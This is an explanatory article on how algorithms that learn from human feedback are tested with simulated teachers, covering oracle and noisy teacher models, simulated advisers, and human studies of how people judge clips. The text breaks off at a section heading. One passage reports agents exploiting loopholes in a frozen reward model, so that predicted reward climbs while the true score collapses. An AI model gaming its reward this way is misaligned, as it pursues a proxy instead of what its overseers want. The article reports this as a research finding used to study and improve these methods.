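# Evaluating reinforcement learning algorithms with simulated humans: the risks of overly rational teacher models

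## Why algorithms that learn from people are tested on simulated people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action according to its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. In the standard setting, a designer writes a reward function, which returns a number after every step. The return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, often with later steps counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

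For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what people want. People can usually still tell a better attempt from a worse one. Preference-based reinforcement learning therefore learns a reward function from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours, then trains a policy on that function. The broader family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its best-known product is ChatGPT, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

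Researchers mostly test algorithms that learn from people with a simulated teacher, a program that gives the feedback a human would otherwise give. They have long done this, and the practice continues. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) take their labels from scripts that consult a known reward function, and describe this as common practice. How well a good result with a simulated teacher predicts performance with real people depends on how that teacher produces its feedback.

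### The preference-learning loop

The modern form of the algorithm comes from Christiano and colleagues. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy. The program cuts short clips, called segments, from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a teacher two at a time. In the 2017 experiments, each segment lasted one to two seconds. The teacher marks one segment as better, marks the two as equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network, called the reward model, then learns to predict rewards that fit the comparisons collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The cycle must repeat because the improved policy reaches situations that none of the earlier comparisons covered.

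Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward over segment A and R(B) for the total over segment B. The probability that the teacher prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

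The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, A has a 50% chance. If A's total is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

The reward model starts with arbitrary predictions, and training corrects them by minimising a cross-entropy loss. For a set of labelled pairs the loss is

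$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

where y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. In plain terms, the loss is a penalty for surprise. If the reward model gave the chosen segment a 90% probability, the pair adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it gave the chosen segment only 10%, the pair adds 2.3. Training shifts the predicted rewards so that the segments teachers chose come out ahead.

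Under the formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference between the segments grows, but people still make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore built a 10% chance that the human answers at random into the reward model's predictions.

### The oracle teacher

The same formula can also run in the other direction, and generate choices from a reward function that is already known. This is how most simulated teachers work. The experimenter takes a task that comes with a reward function, such as the score of a video game, and hides that function from the learner. This ground-truth reward drives the simulated teacher, and usually it also scores the result. A further number, the rationality constant β (beta), sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option:

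$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. With a reward difference of 1, the teacher picks the better segment 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the teacher becomes the oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher ground-truth reward. A value of β means little by itself, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the choices as multiplying β by ten.

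Language-model researchers simulate people in the same way. In *DxHF* (2025), a study of an interface that helps people compare chatbot answers, a language model rates the helpfulness of two texts from 0 to 1, and a choice rule with a rationality constant turns the ratings into a preference. The ground truth is the model's ratings instead of a game score, but the step from values to choices is much the same.

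### Why researchers simulate the teacher

The first reason is that human feedback costs money, although not much for a single training run. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and each experiment with real feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which costs 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly 25 dollars for the computing in one Atari run.

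Comparing algorithms requires even more labels. Testing one change to an algorithm on seven Atari games, with three runs per game and 5,500 labels per run, takes about 115,000 labels, or about 115 hours of watching clips at the same rate. A serious comparison involves several such changes, usually after some failed attempts and tuning. Labels for language models cost more because the annotator has to read. For *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on models that follow instructions, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about 3,000 dollars to label one training set and another 242 dollars each time they evaluated another model. Their simulated judges cut the price of 1,000 comparisons from 300 dollars to 12.

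The effort of collecting human feedback cannot be the only reason for using simulated people. Luu and colleagues designed their method to work from as few as ten labelled pairs, which a person could supply in a minute or so, and they still used scripted teachers for their benchmark tests. Unlike people, a scripted teacher gives the same answers on every run and in every laboratory. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular learning curve on one of their simulated robots to a single contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. On two other robots, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. They averaged their simulated-teacher results over three or five runs but had only one run per task with human feedback, so a reader cannot tell how much of any gap between the two is due to chance.

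The remaining reason is the score. When a person teaches an agent something new, there may be no number to say how well it went. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the evidence that they succeeded is a video. With a simulated teacher the experimenter knows exactly what the teacher wanted. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect simulated teacher, give this as a reason for simulating at all: nobody has access to the reward function inside a human head. Their measure is the normalised return:

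$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the policy trained on feedback}}{\text{average return of a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward}}$$

If a policy trained on comparisons earns 600 points of ground-truth reward and a policy trained directly on that reward earns 800, the normalised return is 0.75. The missing quarter is the return the algorithm lost by having to learn the goal from comparisons.

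A normalised return can exceed 1. With 1,400 simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on simulated robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward came earlier, for behaviour that typically leads to success. Papers also normalise returns differently. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) sets 0 at the return of a random policy and 1 at the best return that any of its own set-ups achieved, so its numbers are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

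### The case for a teacher that never errs

None of these reasons requires the simulated teacher to be perfect, since a program that makes mistakes can also be cheap and repeatable. The argument for a perfect teacher, or oracle, is that it makes failures easier to diagnose, as Ibarz and colleagues explain. If an agent trained on an oracle's comparisons plays a game badly, the reward model may have failed to fit the labels, or the agent may have failed to maximise the reward the model predicts. If people supplied the labels, they may also have mislabelled some pairs or wanted something other than a high score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, annotators marked the character's death as bad, though the game's score does not penalise it. With an oracle, only the first two causes remain, and the experimenter can separate them by plotting the learned reward against the true one. Ibarz and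 colleagues did this and found that in most games the reward model trained on oracle labels followed the true reward reasonably well.

Knowing the true reward also lets researchers check whether an agent is really improving. When the same researchers trained a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model, the agent found loopholes in the model in three of the nine games, and its predicted reward climbed while its actual score collapsed. Without the actual score, the rising predicted reward would have looked like progress.

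The oracle is most useful for ablations, experiments that remove one component of an algorithm at a time to find out what each contributes. Christiano and colleagues ran theirs entirely on simulated labels. They found that collecting all the comparisons at the start of training was a mistake. On *Pong*, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys. They also found that their method of choosing which pairs to ask about, which favoured pairs where several reward models' predictions differed, made results worse on some tasks. Both findings are about how the algorithm works, and noisy labels would only have made them harder to see.

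An oracle used in this way supports no claim about people, and even critics of simple human models accept part of the case for it. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, acknowledge that researchers choose simple models mainly to keep learning tractable. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend simulated oracles to save time early in a project, but warn that results with human users can differ.

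### One assumption in three places

A single simple assumption can enter the same experiment three times. The learner fits its reward model as if choices followed the Bradley-Terry model for some fixed reward. The simulated teacher chooses by that model, or by its error-free limit. The score then comes from the reward function that produced the teacher's answers. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses one reward model both to generate the training choices, through the Bradley-Terry formula, and to grade the result, through the model's choice probabilities. That reward model was about 75% accurate on two standard sets of preference data, so it only roughly approximates even the choices it imitates. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of people as rational, or at least unbiased, are too simple for designing or evaluating algorithms. Doing well in such an experiment shows that an algorithm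 can recover a fixed reward from choices of the assumed kind, but not whether people choose that way.

### Three uses of a simulated human

So far the simulated human has mostly given feedback by labelling behaviour, and the learner trains on those labels. A simulated human can also play the user and take part in the interaction itself. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines the aim as an agent that can simulate every action a specific user might take on a specific task with a specific system. User simulators are now usually language models that type the user's side of a conversation. Finally, a simulated human can judge finished systems by scoring or ranking them.

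Errors have different effects in each role. A bad source of feedback teaches the agent the wrong goal. A bad user simulator creates situations that real users would not, or leaves out ones that they would. A bad judge doesn't change the system but scores it incorrectly.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, illustrates the difference between the last two roles. In one condition, a simulated user read four transcripts of a real person's conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with all four models before ranking them. The first condition tests only the simulated user's judgement, since the real person wrote the human half of the dialogue. Results in the second also depend on whether the simulated user talks as that person would.

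Using separate programs for training feedback and evaluation does not by itself make them independent. Dubois and colleagues trained models on feedback from 13 simulated annotators, flipping a quarter of the answers at random, and then evaluated the models with the same annotators without the flips. The researchers say both versions represent the same underlying preferences, so any preference that the annotators do not share with people would affect both training and evaluation.

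## Specifying a simulated teacher

A simulated teacher that makes mistakes needs a rule for when to make them. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues wrote a short program called SimTeacher, which takes two segments with their ground-truth rewards and either labels the pair or discards it. Five settings control its behaviour, and one combination of them produces the oracle teacher.

A small example shows what each setting does. Segment A lasts three steps and earns rewards of 4, 1 and 1, a total of 6. Segment B earns 1, 1 and 3.5, a total of 5.5. A has the higher total, but its largest reward comes first and B's comes last.

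### The SimTeacher algorithm

SimTeacher begins with a skip test. It adds up the rewards in each segment and discards the pair if even the higher total falls below a skip threshold:

$$\max\big(R(A),\, R(B)\big) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$$

With a threshold of 7, the program discards the example pair because the better segment earned only 6. This test models a person who sees nothing desirable in either clip and declines to choose. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors this option, so a teacher that always answers leaves out something real annotators could do. A person might also decline because the clips are good in different ways or because it is hard to see what the robot is doing, but SimTeacher never skips a pair for those reasons.

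Next comes a tie test. If the totals are closer than a second threshold, the label is a tie:

$$\big|R(A) - R(B)\big| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$$

The example pair differs by 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 produces a tie. This assumes that people see no difference below a fixed limit, and that they admit it. The sharp cutoff is artificial, since a gap of 0.59 always gives a tie and a gap of 0.61 never does, but forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips would also be odd. A tie also trains the reward model to predict similar totals for the two segments.

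If the pair passes both tests, the program chooses a segment at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. Lee and colleagues keep the usual formula but replace each segment's total reward with a weighted sum, which depends on a discount factor γ (gamma):

$$R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t(A)$$

Here H is the number of steps in the segment and r_t(A) is the reward A earns at step t. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Discounting in reinforcement learning normally shrinks later rewards, but this discount shrinks the earlier ones. This weighting represents a viewer who mostly remembers how the clip ended. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.81 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 5.14 and B is worth 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 3.5 = 5.21, so the preference reverses.

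With the rationality constant β at 1 and no discounting, the program picks A with probability 0.62. This kind of noise makes it err mostly on close choices and rarely on obvious ones, as people plausibly do. The learner's reward model has the same assumption about errors built in, so this is a fairly easy test.

Finally, the program reverses the chosen label with probability ε (epsilon). This is uniform noise, meaning that the error is equally likely on every comparison, however obvious the answer. It stands for accidents such as pressing the wrong key. If p is the probability of choosing A before the flip, the probability that the learner receives the label A is

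$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the simulated teacher picks the better option with probability at most 0.9. In their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so this implies that about 5% of labels on easy pairs are wrong, half the rate that ε = 0.1 produces.

### Six teachers from five settings

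Lee and colleagues define six teachers. The oracle has β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five changes one of these settings. The thresholds in the table are chosen for the example.

| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Label for the example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | A with probability 0.62 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
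| Skip | Skip threshold above zero (here 7) | None; the pair is discarded |
| Equal | Tie threshold above zero (here 0.6) | Tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

Researchers can trace a drop in performance to one kind of imperfection by changing one setting at a time. Lee and colleagues concede that none of these teachers may match a real person exactly, and suggest combining them. For example, a teacher with both β = 1 and ε = 0.1 would label A as better with probability 0.60.

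The teachers differ in whether more labels would help. Skip and Equal withhold a preference on some pairs but never prefer the worse segment. Stoc and Mistake sometimes prefer it, but if they labelled the same pair a hundred times, the majority would very likely favour A. Myopic is the only one of the six with a consistent bias. It would answer B every time, so repeating the query would not correct the error.

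Longer clips strengthen that bias. Lee and colleagues use clips of 50 steps for their two walking tasks and 25 for their two robot-arm tasks. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight, and the final ten steps carry about 65% of the total. In the three-step example, the first step still keeps 81% of its weight, so the real Myopic teacher is much more short-sighted than the one in the example.

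Two inconsistencies could mislead anyone who copies these settings. The appendix to the B-Pref paper gives Mistake an error rate of 0, which would make it identical to Oracle, but the main text and the code that Lee and colleagues released both use 0.1. The code also uses β = −1 to mark a perfectly rational teacher, whereas in the formula that value would describe someone who tends to prefer the worse segment.

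A skip threshold of zero turns skipping off only if rewards are never negative. On a task with a reward of −1 per step, every segment's total is below zero, so the algorithm as printed would discard every pair. Exact ties are also a problem, because the written definition of the oracle resolves them in favor of the second segment. This hardly matters with B-Pref's dense rewards, which differ at almost every step, but if most segments earned no reward, it would fill the data with meaningless preferences.

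### Why β means nothing without the reward scale

Suppose the task's designer had multiplied all the rewards by ten, so that A earned 60 and B earned 55. The clips would look the same, and a person watching them would have no reason to answer differently. But the gap would now be 5, and Stoc, with β still at 1, would pick A with probability 0.993 instead of 0.62, making it almost an oracle on such pairs.

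Longer clips have a similar effect. If one behaviour earns 0.1 more than another at every step, the gap is 2.5 after 25 steps and 5 after 50, so Stoc's chance of choosing correctly rises from 92% to 99%. People may also judge longer clips more reliably, but in the formula the size of the improvement depends on the arbitrary units of the reward.

Lee and colleagues set β to 1 on all their tasks, though they note that the tasks have different reward scales. The Stoc teacher is therefore noisier on some tasks than on others, and a larger drop in performance on one task may only mean that its rewards are small. The share of pairs on which the teacher contradicts the ground-truth reward is easier to interpret than β, and an experimenter can measure it directly.

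### Thresholds that move with the agent

The skip and tie thresholds have the same problem with units. A tie threshold of 3 might cover almost every pair on one task and none on another. Here Lee and colleagues do correct for scale, with an adaptive threshold:

$$\delta_{\text{adapt}} = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{adapt}}$$

H is the segment length, T is the episode length, and R_avg is the average return of the current policy. The last factor sets how strict the threshold is, and Lee and colleagues use 0.1 throughout. Suppose a segment has 50 steps, an episode has 1,000, and the policy currently earns 600 per episode. An average segment earns 50/1,000 × 600 = 30. The threshold is a tenth of that, or 3. Skip discards a pair if both segments earn less than 3. Equal labels a pair as a tie if the segments' returns differ by less than 3.

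The threshold also changes during training. When the same agent earned 60 per episode, the threshold was 0.3. For Skip, this means the teacher's standards rise as the agent improves, as a human teacher's might. For Equal, it means that a gap of 1 point produces a clear preference early in training and a tie later. This is harder to defend, because people who have watched an agent for hours may well get better at spotting small differences. The formula also assumes positive returns. If returns are negative, the tie threshold falls below zero and the teacher never calls a tie.

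### Advisers who recommend actions

Some algorithms take advice during the task instead of comparisons between finished clips. A person watches the agent and either approves or disapproves of its last action (evaluative advice) or recommends the next one (informative advice). A program that simulates this person needs a way to determine what the agent should do in a given state, which a reward function alone does not provide. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that simulated users only work for problems where some solution or relevant knowledge already exists.

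The test case is Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The best policy is simply to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The simulated adviser starts with this rule, and the experimenter then makes its advice worse in controlled ways.

Accuracy is the probability that a piece of advice is right for the current state. To lower it, the program sometimes replaces correct advice with wrong advice. Availability is the probability that the adviser responds on a given step, since people look away, hesitate or get bored. Bignold and colleagues varied both from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, which gave 36 simulated users, and ran each one 100 times. Researchers can use such a grid to find where an algorithm breaks down without knowing the true human values in advance. The performance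 of their agent, which received evaluative advice, dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%. If people are far more accurate than that, their exact accuracy matters less.

The third control is the teacher's knowledge level. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), tests agents that remember and reuse advice, and limits some advisers to part of the Mountain Car valley. One adviser covers every state, another only the left slope, another the lower half of that slope, and the last a narrow strip at the bottom. Each adviser stays silent outside its area. This fits a person who knows part of a task well and knows where that knowledge ends, but not someone who gives confident advice about everything.

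The same experiments include a simulated car that earns reward for speed and loses 100 points for a collision. Bignold and colleagues could not easily write down the best policy for the car, so their adviser only recommends steering away from obstacles. Sometimes the fastest line runs close to a wall, and the advice is then bad because the adviser's goal is narrower than the reward function. Such an adviser seems at least as realistic as one that knows the best action and occasionally recommends another.

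For Mountain Car, Bignold and colleagues took their "realistic" settings from a trial with people. An informative adviser is 94.9% accurate and responds on 47.3% of steps; an evaluative one is 48.5% accurate and responds on 26.9%. "Optimistic" advisers are always accurate and respond on every step, and "pessimistic" ones have half the realistic values. Halving accuracy is a questionable way to model a poor adviser here, because the pessimistic evaluative adviser is right only 24% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would give 50%. An agent could do the opposite of what it was told and be right about three times out of four, so this adviser resembles someone who misleads the agent deliberately or has the buttons reversed more than someone who is careless.

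*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which involved 20 university students, ten for each type of advice. They had already heard the correct strategy, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the evaluators' poor score. They had half a second per step to respond, and the researchers suspect that many answers arrived one step late. A late recommendation to accelerate left is usually still right, because neighbouring states tend to call for the same action, but a late "no" may land on an action that deserved a "yes", because an untrained agent acts almost at random. If this is correct, the 48.5% reflects the interface and the task as much as the people, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a fact about human accuracy in another experiment.

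Wrong recommendations also clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. The simulated adviser spreads its errors evenly over all states. Bignold and colleagues suggest simulating latency separately by delaying some of the feedback, which would put errors closer to where people made them. They also suggest adding a bias towards praise. The trial supports this, since 66% of the evaluations were positive on average, with individual students ranging from 57% to 100%. A single adviser built from averages loses the variation between students, although one of their principles is that simulated users should vary and sometimes behave in unlikely ways.

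### Six types of feedback from one reward function

People can teach in ways other than comparing or advising. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulate six types of feedback on the same tasks so that researchers can compare the types. They start with recordings of agents at many stages of training, which include both good and bad behaviour, and with several expert policies trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

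| Feedback | How the program produces it | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts segments by return into ten bins of equal width and scores them 1 to 10 | They use the whole scale evenly |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher return; leaves out near-ties | They see any difference above a set size |
| Demonstration | Runs the expert policies from a saved state and keeps the best result | They can do the task as well as a trained agent |
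| Correction | Pairs a segment with an expert's attempt from the same starting point, if that attempt earned more | Their corrections always improve on the original |
| Description | Groups similar states and actions and reports each group's average reward | They can put a number on a type of situation |
| Descriptive preference | Prefers the group with the higher average reward | They can rank types of situation |

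The main argument for this design is that every type of feedback derives from the same reward function, either directly or through the experts, so differences in results should reflect the form of the feedback and not a change in the teacher's reward function. However, Metz and colleagues point out that ratings follow the true reward exactly, while demonstrations are only as good as the experts, which may not have found the best policy.

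A single outlier can change the ratings of other segments. Suppose returns in the recordings run from 0 to 100. A segment that earns 73 falls in the eighth bin and gets a rating of 8. If one segment had earned 1,000, each bin would be 100 points wide and the same segment would get a 1. A human rater might also adjust the scale after seeing an exceptional segment, but probably not by that much. The comparisons leave out pairs whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation, so the dataset lacks the hardest cases, where people would presumably disagree most.

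Descriptions are the type of feedback least like what a person would naturally give. Each one pairs an averaged set of sensor readings and actions, which may not match any moment that occurred, with the correct average reward. In the experiments, the program supplies 10,000 of them. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, which shows how useful it would be if people could provide it, but Metz and colleagues recognise that it would be difficult to collect from them.

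Metz and colleagues also use one noise scheme for all six feedback types. Where possible, they add noise to the rewards behind the feedback rather than to the finished labels. For ratings, they add Gaussian noise and keep the result between 1 and 10. For comparisons, the noise can reverse the order of the two segments' rewards, mostly when the rewards were already close, so the errors resemble those of Stoc more than those of Mistake. Their β is the noise level, so a higher β means more errors, the reverse of the rationality constant.

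Demonstrations have no reward label to disturb, so the program adds noise to the recorded states and actions. This simulates an expert who knows the task but performs it imprecisely. It can't represent a person who misunderstands the task, who would produce smooth, confident demonstrations of the wrong thing. Metz and colleagues describe their noise model as simple and recommend fitting it to measurements of people.

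They also explored a different source of ratings and comparisons, based on how a segment turned out relative to what an expert would have achieved. They call the measure the optimality gap:

$$\Delta = V_e(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^H V_e(s_H)\Big)$$

V_e(s) is the return the expert expects from state s onwards. The segment starts at state s_0 and ends at state s_H. In this formula, γ is the ordinary discount on later rewards. A small gap means the agent did about as well as the expert would have.

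If we ignore the discount, a clip that starts in a position worth 100, earns 30 and ends in a position worth 60 has a gap of 10. A clip that starts in a position worth 50, earns 20 and ends in one worth 30 has a gap of 0. A teacher that adds up rewards prefers the first clip because it earned more, while a teacher that uses the gap prefers the second because the agent did as well as it could from a poor start. Metz and colleagues argue that using the gap is closer to how people judge behaviour, since people compare it with what they expected. The gap also helps the teacher judge clips that contain few rewards or none.

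This measure depends on the expert's estimates, which can be wrong. Metz and colleagues used the ground-truth reward for their main experiments. The two measures were almost the same on their simulated walking robots anyway, because the expert's estimates barely changed between the start and end of a clip unless the robot fell over.

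## How real teachers differ from the simulated ones

Metz and colleagues argued that people judge a clip against what they expected of the agent, while most simulated teachers only add up the clip's reward. Experiments with people support a version of this idea, but people don't always use the same standard. They may compare the agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, with what they think the agent can do, or with its recent behaviour.

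### Shortfall from the best available behaviour

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the summed reward of a segment its partial return. They propose that people respond instead to its regret, the amount by which the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a predictable outcome, the regret of a segment A that runs from state s_0 to state s_H is

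$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(A) + V^*(s_H)\big)$$

V*(s) is the return that an optimal policy would earn from state s onwards. This is the optimality gap with a perfect policy in place of the trained expert, and without discounting. The partial return model is the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The regret model puts regret in place of total reward and reverses the sign, since less regret is better:

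$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a door. Two clips each start five steps from the door and last two steps. The robot walks towards the door in clip A and away from it in clip B. Both clips earn −2, so a teacher that adds up reward has no preference. Regret is the best possible return from the start, here −5, minus the sum of the clip's reward and the best possible return from where it ends. Clip A ends three steps from the door, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A teacher that follows regret picks A 98% of the time, and nearly anyone would pick A too.

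The two rules can also rank the same two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

To find out which rule people follow, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost one or two. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Everyone had learned the reward function beforehand, so the study mainly tests how people turn a known reward into a choice.

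Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model assigned an average (geometric mean) probability of 57% to the choices people made, and the partial return model assigned 54%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The difference is real, but neither model comes close to describing an individual's answers.

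The difference also affected learning, though mainly when labels were scarce. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 human preferences, a learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal performance more often than one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more preferences, both always reached near-optimal performance. But the full dataset includes a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected only to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model led to policies worse than random ones.

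Regret models also make the questionable assumptions that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard in an unfamiliar task, and that they prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a foolish one that got lucky, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) relaxes the first assumption. In its model, people compare partial trajectories by adding the summed reward to their own, possibly wrong, estimate of the final state's value.

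How people choose also depends on how the experimenter asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of delivery game and changed only the question, with nine people per version. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted them towards regret, but not significantly. Displaying one of the two quantities on the screen had a clearer effect. Choices shifted towards partial return among the 39 people who saw it for each segment, and towards regret among the 43 who saw that instead, compared with the 42 who saw neither.

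Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity to make people fit the algorithm's assumptions. This also gives a limited defence of the standard simulated teacher, which may be a reasonable model of labellers trained to add up rewards. Ten people given this training followed partial return more closely. But the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly, so a better match between people and the assumed model did not guarantee better learning.

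### What the labeller thinks the agent can do

Regret compares the agent with a perfect one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if labellers have a less capable agent in mind. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Suppose the short road is worth 10 points if the car stays on it and −50 if it falls, and the long road is always worth 6. A labeller who expects the car to fall 2% of the time values the short road at 8.8 and prefers it. One who expects a fall 10% of the time values it at 4 and prefers the long road. Both labellers assign the same points to each outcome, and their preferences differ only because they disagree about how well the car drives.

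Dandekar and colleagues express this with the advantage of an action:

$$\text{Adv}_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s)$$

V_π(s) is the expected return from state s under a policy π, and Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. The advantage, Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), is positive if taking the action gives a higher expected return than following π from the start. In the regret model, π is the optimal policy, and the regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its advantages. In the belief-based model, π is the policy the labeller imagines the agent will follow.

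To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers recruited 259 people to give feedback on a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

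People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect among ordinary annotators is uncertain.

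Labellers with more accurate beliefs about an agent don't always train it better. In a separate experiment, Dandekar and colleagues used simulated labellers to train agents to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs. When the agents acted at random half the time, a labeller who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one who assumed the agent always controlled its actions. But when the agents acted at random 10% of the time, the labeller with the wrong assumption did better, with 3.11 against 1.47.

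### Feedback that depends on how the agent is doing

When people train an agent live by rewarding or punishing each action, their feedback depends on the agent's recent behaviour as well as the action itself. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

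The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two of three episodes, the "bad" dogs walked straight through the green squares, the "alright" dogs took a safe but roundabout route, and the "good" dogs took the shortest safe one. In the last episode, every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers then compared how workers rated the first step of that episode, which was identical for all the dogs.

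| Earlier behaviour | Median rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 9.8 |
| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the others punished. An ordinary simulated adviser, such as the one for Mountain Car, would give a step the same feedback every time, apart from random errors.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy. An improvement earns praise, which fades as the new action becomes a habit. If the agent later finds something better, the same action earns criticism. An algorithm that assumes each action has a fixed rating can wrongly lower its estimate of an action when the praise fades. In their robot experiments, the researchers give an example of how an earlier algorithm, TAMER, can unlearn behaviour for this reason.

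The advantage does not fully explain the ratings, though. An "alright" dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, because it is doing neither better nor worse than usual, yet workers punished it about as much as they punished the "good" dog for getting worse. They were probably also comparing the dog with the behaviour they wanted. A simulated teacher that used only the advantage over the current policy would give no feedback in a case where these people punished the dog.

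### Reward as guidance and encouragement

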